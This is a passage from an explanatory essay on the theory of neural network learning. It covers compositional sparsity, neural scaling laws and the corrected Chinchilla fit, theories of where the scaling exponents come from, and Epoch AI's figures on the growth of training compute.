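A function of many variables may also be easy because it breaks down into simple steps, as the sum of two teachers did. Danhofer and colleagues call a function compositionally sparse if each step takes at most a small, constant number of inputs and the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of variables.

Tomaso Poggio and colleagues proved in 2017 how much this helps. For a function of d variables built from two-input steps with limited slope, the parameters needed for an error of ε are of the order of:

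- ε^(−d) for a network with one hidden layer
- d × ε^(−2) for a deep network whose connections match the steps

The number of input variables, d, is now a multiplying factor instead of appearing in the exponent. The new exponent, 2, is the number of inputs to each step.

Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, gives an example with eight variables:

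f = ((x₁x₂)(x₃x₄)) ((x₅x₆)(x₇x₈))

The steps form a binary tree in which four multiplications combine the variables in pairs, two more combine those results, and a seventh gives the output. Suppose every variable lies between 0 and 1 and we want an error of at most 0.1. A grid over all eight variables takes 10⁸ parameters. A grid over the two inputs of one multiplication takes 10², so seven multiplications would take 700.

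That count is too low, because errors build up along the tree. Each multiplication passes on at most the sum of the errors in its inputs and then adds its own. If each step adds an error of ε, the error can reach 3ε after the second level and 7ε at the output. To keep the total below 0.1, ε has to be 1/70, which takes 70² = 4,900 parameters per step and about 34,000 in all. This is still about 3,000 times fewer than the grid needs. For a tree with about 1,000 variables, the same reasoning gives roughly 10¹¹ parameters, compared with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for the grid.

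The need for data falls in a similar way. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, 2025) shows that deep networks achieve Stone's rate, up to logarithmic factors, with the number of variables replaced by the largest number of inputs to any step. For two-input steps with limited slope, halving the squared error takes about four times the data, regardless of the number of variables.

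Guarantees of this kind usually require the network to have fewer parameters than training examples. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*. They don't limit the network's width, but they do limit its norm, which they calculate by multiplying together the overall size of the weights in each layer. They describe large models such as GPT-4 as having more parameters than training examples. This is true of many image classifiers, but Qwen3-8B, for example, was trained on 4,500 tokens per parameter.

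For a binary tree of slope-limited steps, their bound on the squared error falls as n^(−1/(6 log₂ d + 2)). The number of variables now enters the exponent only through its logarithm. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the three guarantees compare as follows:

| Variables | Data to halve the squared error, no structure (Stone) | Binary tree, limited parameters (Tang) | Binary tree, limited norm (Huang and colleagues) |
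|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 times | 4 times | 1 million times |
| 64 | 9 billion times | 4 times | 270 billion times |
| 1,024 | 3 × 10¹⁵⁴ times | 4 times | 5 × 10¹⁸ times |

Below about 80 variables, the new bound is worse than the one that ignores the structure. Huang and colleagues don't claim the new bound is the best possible, and wide networks may well need much less data. Their result shows that the exponential dependence on d disappears even for very wide networks, but the bound is still too large to explain why such networks learn well in practice.

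### Whether real tasks have this structure

Danhofer and colleagues claim that compositional sparsity is nearly universal, since it is present in every function that a computer can evaluate in a number of operations that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Poggio's proof starts from a program that computes the function to some fixed precision. At each step, a simple rule updates the program's memory, and each new value depends on only about three old ones. Writing out every operation gives a large circuit of small gates. A few neurons can reproduce each gate, so a deep network of manageable size can reproduce the whole program.

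The proof is sound, but it implies that compositional sparsity is too common to explain why some tasks are easier than others. Encryption and the hash functions from the debate over van Rooij and colleagues' theorem are quick to compute, so they are compositionally sparse too. "Manageable" can also be very large. A program that takes d³ operations on the 3,072 variables of a small image needs a circuit of about 30 billion gates.

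Some functions of interest may not be quick to compute. Poggio considers the functions behind language and reasoning likely to be quick to compute, but those behind emotions and drives less likely. Tang notes that applied economists can rarely justify assuming that the function they are studying is compositional, and that checking whether the data lies near a low-dimensional manifold is usually easier.

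Poggio also predicts that, if the theory is right, researchers should be able to delete most of the weights in certain layers of a transformer without losing much accuracy. He mentions reports of deleting up to 99% in some cases. But people usually prune a network after training it at full size on all the data, so these results show that a sparse solution exists, but not that it takes little data to find.

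### Representing a function and learning it

A network that matches a function's steps can represent it efficiently, but a learner trained only on inputs and outputs isn't given those steps. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite a 1986 theorem by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali. Like the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues, it rules out a fast method that can learn every efficiently computable function, but it rests on a different assumption, that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

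Parity functions illustrate the problem. In one example, the inputs are 100 variables, each −1 or +1, and the answer is the product of ten of them, so it depends on whether the number of −1s among those ten is even or odd. A tree of nine multiplications computes this product, as in Poggio's example. Parity also satisfies Barron's condition, because on these inputs it behaves like a single wave of moderate frequency.

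But a learner that doesn't know which ten variables matter gets no partial clues, because no single variable or incomplete group is correlated with the answer. Even someone who knows nine of the ten can only guess. Gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, works by following small correlations, and here it has none to follow until it reaches the right group out of 17 trillion possible groups of ten.

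Slightly more than 100 examples without errors are usually enough to identify the ten variables, and a method designed for parity can find them by solving a set of linear equations. A learner that relies on partial clues would still struggle, and more data of the same kind would do little to help it.

Compare a staircase function of the same ten variables:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀

The last term is the same parity function, but the shorter terms let the learner find its variables one at a time. The variable x₁ is correlated with the answer by itself, so the learner can find it first. It can then find x₂ by checking which remaining variable is correlated with the answer when multiplied by x₁, and so on. This takes ten rounds of at most 100 checks each, instead of a search through 17 trillion groups. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues proved in 2021 that a form of gradient descent that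 trains one layer at a time can learn such functions in polynomial time.

Danhofer and colleagues suggest that the real problems on which networks succeed may resemble staircases. This is plausible, since edges in an image help in recognising shapes, and shapes help in recognising objects. But it is still a conjecture, and most of the supporting theorems concern networks with two or three layers and simplified training methods.

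Engineers can also build some of the structure into the model. Convolutional networks connect each neuron to a small patch of the image. Danhofer and colleagues attribute these networks' success more to this restriction than to the reuse of the same weights across the image.

Training data can also supply structure by including intermediate results, as Guerzhoy argued about calculations on paper. If each parity example also listed the running products x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, each new entry would depend only on the previous entry and one more variable. Danhofer and colleagues show that any efficiently computable function can be learned if there is training data for each of its steps. They suggest that ordinary text provides much of this data, because people write down explanations and calculations as well as conclusions.

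Some evidence suggests that language models form intermediate results. In a 2025 study cited by Danhofer and colleagues, Jack Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced an internal representation of Texas that contributed to the answer, Austin. This shows that a trained model can combine two facts in sequence, but not how many examples it needed to learn to do so.

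Poggio goes further and argues that efficient computability itself makes the steps learnable from a moderate number of examples. His argument requires data that exposes the relevant dependencies, which may not be available for a given task. A model may easily learn a function from a small set of worked solutions but fail to learn it from a much larger set of finished answers, so the number of tokens alone doesn't determine what a model can learn. Danhofer and colleagues list as open questions how much of this intermediate information a learner needs and whether gradient descent can find the steps without it.

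## Measured scaling laws and where their exponents come from

Published estimates of the dimension of text put the data needed to halve a model's error anywhere between 23 times and more than 10¹³ times as much. Engineers therefore measure the cost instead of deriving it. They train many models that differ in one resource, such as parameters or tokens, record the final loss of each, and fit a curve. The usual choice is a power law with a floor:

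L = E + K/X^a

The scaling law is L = E + K/X^a, where L is the loss, X is the amount of the resource, E is the floor, K is a constant and a is the scaling exponent. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log K − a log X, so the excess loss, L − E, is a straight line with slope −a on logarithmic axes. Halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/a) times as much of the resource, which is 2 times as much for an exponent of 1, 4 times for 0.5 and about 1,000 times for 0.1. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats such a law as a local description of the data, since the slope can differ in other ranges of size.

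### From Kaplan's laws to the Chinchilla formula

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found three laws:

- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, when data is ample
- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, when the network is large enough
- L proportional to C^(−0.050), when compute is the limit and the network has the best size for it

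The shape of the network had only a slight effect on the loss, even when the ratio of its width to its depth varied by a factor of 40.

These formulas don't include a minimum loss, so they apply to the whole loss and imply that it would eventually fall to zero. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curves have to flatten before that point, but saw no sign of flattening in the range they tested.

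Hoffmann and colleagues included a floor. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted one formula to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is again the floor. A/N^α is the extra loss of a perfectly trained network with only N parameters. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite sample of text for a finite number of steps. People call this formula the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results.

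The constants they published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the training runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They dropped five outliers and fitted the formula again:

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
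| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

The first fit was wrong because the fitting program stopped too early. It averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the values small enough to trigger the program's stopping rule. The published confidence intervals were also so narrow that justifying them would have required about 600,000 training runs. The paper also rounded β to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens.

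The corrected exponents have standard errors of about 0.02. The constant B has a standard error of nearly 1,300, because a slightly larger exponent with a larger constant fits the same runs almost as well.

These constants explain why Kaplan's exponents look so much smaller. If data is unlimited, going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters reduces the total loss from 2.61 to 2.17. A power law without a floor, fitted to those two numbers, has an exponent of 0.08, close to Kaplan's 0.076. Between 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, the same kind of fit gives 0.02, because by then the floor makes up nearly all of the loss. The excess loss falls with an exponent of 0.348 throughout.

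Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) confirmed in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that the floor matters this much in practice. They fitted losses from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with and without a floor. Leaving it out changed the exponent by a factor of almost two and made the squared error of the fit nearly ten times as large.

The correction also lowers the manifold explanation's estimate of how many dimensions text has. With 0.348, the exponent for excess loss, Sharma and Kaplan's formula gives 11 or 12 dimensions instead of 53.

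### Splitting a fixed compute budget

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large network on little text or a small network on a lot of text, since C ≈ 6ND. Compute-optimal training is the split that gives the lowest loss. At that point, 1% more parameters would reduce the loss by as much as 1% more tokens, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any increase on size. With ten times the compute, they would have made the network 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. They tested this against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, by training Chinchilla with the same compute but a quarter of the parameters. The corrected formula divides up their excess losses as follows:

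| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Excess loss from limited size | Excess loss from limited data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. The table also shows a limit to what extra chips alone could achieve, because an infinitely large network trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have the 0.08 of loss that comes from limited data.

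For Gopher's compute budget, the corrected constants give an optimum of about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. That is 18 tokens per parameter, close to the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used. Their published formula gave only 40 billion parameters, but they chose Chinchilla's size using two other methods, which the fitting error didn't affect.

Under the corrected formula, halving the excess loss takes 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the tokens, and so about 49 times the compute.

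*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget. A smaller model needs less compute each time someone uses it, so developers often train small models on far more tokens per parameter. Qwen3-8B is an extreme case, at 4,500. This practice increases the demand for text.

Researchers have found two main reasons why the recommendations differed. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that Kaplan's team used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, whatever its length. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and models do best if it has come down by the end of training. The losses Kaplan's team measured partway through long runs were therefore too high, which made small datasets look less useful than they are. The other reason is that Kaplan's N leaves out the embedding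 parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers and make up a large share of a small network. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced both recommendations with networks of only two layers. They found that the best N and D grew about equally with compute when N included the embedding parameters, but that leaving those parameters out made N grow as C^0.74, almost exactly as Kaplan's team had found.

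### How far to trust the fitted formula

The Chinchilla formula has five unknown constants, and a fitting program can settle on a poor combination of them. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard precaution of starting the search from every point on a grid of possible values and keeping the best result. The original grid has 4,500 points.

The formula's form is also uncertain. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla runs with a small neural network that assumed no formula, and its average error on runs left out of the fitting was almost half that of the formula. They then fitted a separate data exponent for each model size. Most of these exponents lay between 0.3 and 0.6, with an average of 0.41, so the formula's single value of 0.366 leaves out real variation across model sizes.

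*Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines Chinchilla's exponents with the way Kaplan's team linked parameters and data. On one large set of training runs, its error when extrapolating to larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, but the two formulas did about equally well on the most distant extrapolation.

Many laboratories fix the compute, train models of several sizes, fit a parabola to the losses and read off the best size, which avoids fitting the full formula. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) shows that this shortcut is biased because the true curve is only approximately a parabola, and that the bias carries over into extrapolations.

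Despite these problems, the measured exponents still have some use within the range of the experiments. Extrapolating them by several orders of magnitude would be safer if we knew where they come from.

### Deriving the data exponent from the text itself

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates the data exponent from two properties of a text, without fitting anything to the losses it predicts. The idea is that a model trained on more text can use words further back.

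The first property is how quickly context reduces uncertainty. Let H(n) be the uncertainty about the next token for an ideal predictor that knows the previous n tokens. It falls towards a limit H(∞) as n grows, with diminishing returns:

H(n) − H(∞) ≈ n^(−γ)

The second is how quickly correlations fade. For each pair of tokens, we can compare how often they occur n places apart with how often they would do so by chance. The strength of the strongest pattern in all these comparisons falls with distance:

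correlation at distance n ≈ n^(−β)

This β has nothing to do with the β in the Chinchilla formula, which is the data exponent itself.

A learner doesn't see the true frequencies, only those in its D training tokens. These have random errors of about 1/√D. It can detect a correlation only if the correlation is larger than the noise, which requires n^(−β) to exceed D^(−1/2). The greatest distance at which this holds is the prediction horizon:

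n* ≈ D^(1/(2β))

If the model makes good use of everything within its horizon and nothing beyond it, its loss is about H(n*). Putting the horizon into the formula for H(n) gives

excess loss ≈ (n*)^(−γ) ≈ D^(−γ/(2β))

so the data exponent is γ/(2β). Context that quickly reduces uncertainty makes γ large and data more valuable. Correlations that fade quickly make β large, and then each extension of the horizon costs more text.

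Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They found β by counting pairs of tokens. For γ, they used the losses of trained models as upper limits on H(n) and checked that these limits levelled off as the training data grew. Counting doesn't work for γ because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, and most never occur. Different kinds of network gave consistent values of γ, so it seems to be a property of the text rather than the model.

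| | γ | β | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

They then trained models on samples of different sizes, making sure the networks were large enough for data to be the only limit. For TinyStories, the five smallest samples gave an exponent between 0.177 and 0.195. For WikiText, all eight samples gave an exponent between 0.147 and 0.161. Both ranges overlap the predictions.

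A more demanding test is to examine each context length separately. The theory predicts that the loss with n tokens of context starts to improve only when D reaches about n^(2β). If we divide D by n^(2β) and multiply the loss by n^γ, the curves for all values of n should coincide. They did for both texts, and the agreement became visibly worse when Cagnetta and colleagues changed β by more than its measured uncertainty. The exception was a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, whose curves matched best with a β of about 0.65, and nobody has explained why.

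The derivation assumes that the model quickly learns to use the tokens within its horizon. If it learned this slowly, that slower rate would set the exponent. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss did approach its limit faster than D^(−γ/(2β)), as the theory requires. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for methods that count word sequences, which are subject to the curse of dimensionality as contexts grow longer.

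### How much data it takes to halve the excess loss

For TinyStories, halving the excess loss requires a horizon 8.4 times as long and 2^(1/0.185), or about 42, times as much data. For WikiText, it requires a horizon 13.7 times as long and about 136 times as much data. Given the uncertainty in the exponents, the data multiple ranges from 33 to 56 for TinyStories and from 65 to 390 for WikiText.

Other measurements give far lower costs:

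| Source of the data exponent | Exponent | Data needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText (Cagnetta and colleagues) | 0.141 | 136 times as much |
| TinyStories (Cagnetta and colleagues) | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Chinchilla, first fit (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 0.285 | 11 times |
| Chinchilla, corrected (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 0.366 | 6.7 times |
| Two-layer networks on web text (Barkeshli and colleagues) | 0.51 | 3.9 times |

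Part of the gap may come from the floor, H(∞). Cagnetta and colleagues found both γ and the exponents of their trained models by fitting straight lines to the losses on logarithmic axes, apparently without first subtracting a floor. If H(∞) is well above zero, γ and the exponents come out too small, and the true multiples are lower than 42 and 136. The match between prediction and experiment doesn't rule this out, because the same omission affects both.

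Scale may explain another part. The models in these experiments had between about 100 million and 600 million parameters, and their horizons reached only a few tens of tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues say they tested their theory at the level of a few sentences and leave open whether it holds for trillions of training tokens and contexts of more than 100,000 tokens.

Their own measurements give a reason to doubt a simple extrapolation. In WikiText, correlations fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and the value of 0.94 covers only the shorter distances. Once a model has enough data to use correlations beyond that distance, the theory implies a different exponent. In TinyStories, the exponent shows signs of changing within the experiment. With all 12 sample sizes included, it fell to between 0.149 and 0.175, which barely overlaps the predicted range. Cagnetta and colleagues expect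 this kind of decline when the horizon approaches the longest context the network can process.

I would therefore treat 42 and 136 as results for small models on two particular texts.

### Skills that occur with different frequencies

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge consists of many separate skills, or "quanta", each of which the network either has or lacks. One skill might be closing a bracket, and another continuing a numbered list. In this theory, networks learn the most frequently used skills first.

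The theory assumes that skill frequencies follow Zipf's law, a power law in rank. The second most common word, for example, occurs about half as often as the most common, and the tenth about a tenth as often. If the skill of rank k has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), then after a network has learned n skills, its excess loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the rest, which is about n^(−a).

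If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the exponent for parameters is a. The network has to see a skill a certain number of times to learn it. Skill n occurs about D × n^(−(1+a)) times in D tokens, so the number of skills learned grows as D^(1/(1+a)) and the exponent for data is a/(1+a). *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) finds the same exponent for data.

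The theory can therefore predict one exponent from the other. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent for parameters, a = 0.348, a network must learn 7.3 times as many skills to halve its excess loss. The rarest skill in this larger set occurs about 15 times less often than the rarest in the original set, so the network needs about 15 times as much data. The corrected Chinchilla fit for data gives 6.7 times as much.

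The theory requires the data exponent to be smaller than the parameter exponent. It was smaller in the original fit, but in the corrected fit it is slightly larger, although the difference is within the uncertainty. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly notes that the model predicts the exponent for size accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for the skills directly by grouping a language model's predictions according to which parameters each one would change in training. They treated each group as a skill and found that the groups' frequencies roughly followed a power law with the expected exponent, though they call this result tentative.

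Word frequencies alone can't explain the Zipf exponent of about 1.35 that the skills theory needs. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, measured exponents of 0.935 and 0.944 in two collections of text. At an exponent of 1 or less, the most common skills don't dominate enough for excess loss to fall as a power of the number of skills learned. Skills would have to be more unevenly distributed than words, and the theory doesn't explain why. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* offers a possible explanation by deriving such a distribution from a mathematical model of how data points cluster.

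If the theory is right, the frequencies of skills in the training text set the exponents. A better network can't change those frequencies, but developers could by choosing text in which rare skills occur more often, if such text exists.

### Exponents that come from the network

A network of width m represents each token with m numbers, so it can represent at most m concepts as directions at right angles to each other. Language has far more concepts than that, and language models fit in many of the extra ones by letting the directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it makes each concept interfere a little with the others.

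*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied the effect with a toy network that compresses a list of features into m numbers and then reconstructs it, using a setup that could control how much the features overlapped. When the network kept a separate direction for each feature it stored, it dropped the rare ones, and the loss depended on how frequent those were, much as in the skills theory. When it stored all the features with overlaps, the loss fell in proportion to 1/m, whether the feature frequencies followed a power law, fell exponentially or declined linearly.

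Geometry explains the robustness. If many directions share a space of m dimensions as evenly as possible, the squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. Doubling the width m therefore halves the interference, regardless of what the features represent. The result changed only when feature frequencies were very uneven, in which case the loss fell faster with width.

In four families of open language models with up to about 70 billion parameters, the part of the loss that depends on size fell as m^(−0.91), where m is the model's width, and the overlaps between token representations shrank at about the predicted rate. The parameter count of the Chinchilla models grows as m^2.52, so an exponent of 1 for width corresponds to 0.40 for parameters. The measured exponent for parameters is somewhat lower, at 0.35.

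That work did not include data. Liu and Gore (2026) add it in *Neural Scaling Universality* and make the stronger claim that current language models all share exponents of 1/3 for parameters, 1/3 for data and 1/6 for compute. Halving the excess loss would then take 8 times the parameters, 8 times the data and 64 times the compute.

The exponent for data comes from the softmax, the step that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. To give one token a probability close to 1, the network has to raise that token's score far above the others. As the probability approaches 1, the error signal that drives learning shrinks, and in this analysis the excess loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time. A model that reads each token once needs text in proportion to its training time, so data gets the same exponent. The exponent for parameters comes from two parts of the loss, one that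 falls as 1/m, where m is the network's width, and one that falls roughly as 1/depth, where depth is the number of layers. When width and depth grow in proportion, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, so the loss from both parts falls as the inverse cube root of the number of parameters.

Liu and Gore found exponents between 0.31 and 0.37 for training time in four Pythia models. The corrected Chinchilla exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are also within two standard errors of 1/3. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports that, in toy models, a single softmax that learns to make sharp choices is enough to produce an exponent of 1/3, and that some softmax steps in real language models behave this way.

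The evidence supports an exponent near 1/3 more strongly than it supports a universal law. Many of the fits fix the exponent at 1/3 and adjust only the constants, so they show that 1/3 is compatible with the losses but don't rule out nearby values. Barkeshli and colleagues also found separate data exponents of 0.3 to 0.6 in the same Chinchilla runs, which fit poorly with a single value.

Liu and Gore suggest how their theory and that of Cagnetta and colleagues could both hold. Early in training, a network's predictions are spread over many tokens, the softmax has little effect, and the text determines the exponent. Later, the predictions sharpen and the exponent rises towards 1/3. On this account, the small experiments on WikiText describe the early stage, and large models need about 8 times the data for each halving instead of 136. In much longer training runs on the same two texts, the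 exponents should continue to differ between the texts under Cagnetta's theory but converge under Liu and Gore's.

### Power laws from data that contains none

In both the skills theory and the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, the power law in the loss comes from power laws in the text. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the loss can follow a power law when the data contains none. They built a random network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 links and generated sequences by walking from point to point, choosing each link with equal probability. Neither the links nor the walks follow a power law. The training task was to predict the next point.

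Small transformers still showed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. For data, the best exponential curve had about 24 times the squared error of the power law. The sequences are made of separate symbols with no obvious smooth surface underneath, so the manifold explanation doesn't seem to apply either.

Counting how often each point follows another would make the excess loss fall as 1/D. The transformers, which had to learn that only the last point mattered, improved more slowly.

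Barkeshli and colleagues then moved towards real language in stages, using sequences generated by increasingly capable models:

| Training sequences | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs only | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Output of a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Output of a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Extra parameters help less when sequences are more complex, while the exponent for data hardly changes. So the data affects the exponents, even though scaling laws can appear without power laws in the data. These networks had only two layers and processed 50 tokens at a time, which excludes most of the structure that makes longer texts hard to predict.

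### Whether better methods can raise the exponents

Barkeshli and colleagues also report some of the few results in which changing the training method, but not the text, seems to raise an exponent. In their small networks, the exponent for parameters rose from about 0.35 to 0.5 when they changed the rule for setting the initial weights and learning rates as the network gets wider. With the higher exponent, halving the part of the loss due to limited model size would take 4 times the parameters instead of about 7. They call the evidence preliminary, and other settings also differed between the two sets of experiments.

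Making parameters more effective would not relieve a shortage of text, because it would shift the best split of a compute budget towards data. Ten times the compute would then call for 3.8 times the tokens instead of 3.2 times.

Cagnetta and colleagues believe their exponent may be a fundamental limit for today's language models, because it depends only on the text. Other deep networks might have the same exponent and differ only in the constant that multiplies the power law. But they mention toy languages in which convolutional networks learn from less data than their formula predicts, because these networks automatically apply a pattern learned in one position to every other position. Nobody knows whether natural language allows a similar advantage. In Liu and Gore's theory, better text wouldn't raise the exponents, but a network without the usual softmax might.

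Bahri and colleagues found that the exponents shifted with noisy images, which suggests that architecture alone doesn't determine them. The training text probably affects the exponents of language models too, at least at small scale. I think there is too little evidence to say how much it affects them in the largest models.

Most known improvements reduce the constant without changing the exponent. Ord found this for algorithms in general, and Liu and Gore cite Muon, a recent training method that speeds up learning by a constant factor. Such gains can still save a lot of data. Reducing the constant by 10% has the same effect as using 1.4 times the data if the exponent is 1/3, and 2.1 times if it is 0.141. But the saving is the same factor at every scale, whereas the benefit of a higher exponent grows as the loss falls. Cutting the excess loss to a quarter takes about 18,600 times the data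 with an exponent of 0.141, and about 1,800 times with an exponent of 0.185.

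## How fast training compute grows and what could slow it

Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, each halving of the excess loss takes about 49 times the compute, so progress through scale depends on how fast compute can grow and for how long. The research group Epoch AI tracks both the training runs and the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives these rates:

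| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |

Frontier models here are those that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. Their training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

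### Where the fivefold growth comes from

The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it times the compute each dollar buys. Multiplying the growth factors for spending (3.5) and compute per dollar (1.49) gives about 5.2, close to the measured factor of 5. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and better chips for the rest.

The two rates cover different years, and the one for chips is uncertain. Epoch AI measures chip performance per dollar by adding up the peak speed of the AI chips sold each quarter and dividing by what buyers paid for them. The 90% range for its growth is a factor of 1.36 to 1.66 a year, which puts the product of the two rates between 4.8 and 5.8. Performance per dollar also improves unevenly, rising only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over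 the market.

Training runs don't reach a chip's peak speed, so the compute a dollar buys may grow faster or more slowly than this trend. The measure also multiplies a chip's operations by the bits each one uses, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as precise doesn't count as an improvement. A developer that trains with less precise numbers can therefore get more FLOP per dollar than the trend implies.

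The same multiplication explains the growth of chip supply. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that the large cloud companies increase their capital spending by about 70% a year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives about 2.5, which matches the growth in chip sales. Training compute has outgrown chip supply because spending on the largest runs has doubled roughly twice as often as spending on AI hardware in general.

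Each new training run has used a larger share of the world's chips, and for longer. An earlier Epoch AI count found that Nvidia's installed computing power had grown by 2.3 times a year since 2019. At the time of the count, the Hopper generation still made up 77% of that power. Training runs have also become about 1.4 times as long each year. Since training compute has grown 5 times a year, that leaves a factor of 5/(2.3 × 1.4), or about 1.55 a year, most of which presumably comes from putting a larger share of the chips into a single run. Over six years, longer runs would account for a factor of 7.5 and larger shares for a factor of 14, but run length and chip share both have upper limits.

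### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. Instead, OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how OpenAI allocated its compute. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text (pre-training), then refine it using tasks and feedback (post-training). Until 2024, they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then new methods for training "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, made extra post-training so effective that a model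 could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, pre-training would cost only $20 million and post-training would still cost $2 million, so the final run would cost $22 million instead of $202 million. The tenfold reduction in pre-training cost is a rough estimate and varies by benchmark. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time than it could spare while competing with Anthropic.

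A saving like this doesn't last long. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months, and after that, tripling post-training again would take nearly as much compute as tripling both. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to resume its growth, and GPT-6 to use more of it than GPT-4.5.

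The trend of fivefold annual growth in training compute describes the largest models, which aren't always the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied it by 56. The models trained with the most compute, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat smaller rivals.

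The trend also counts only the compute used in final training runs. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even as its flagship model's final run got smaller. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

### How uncertain the estimates are

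OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but we can't use the 5× rate to check whether Epoch AI's prediction came true. In May 2026, You wrote that Epoch AI had only limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025. The rate is well supported for 2020 to 2024 but much less so for the last two years.

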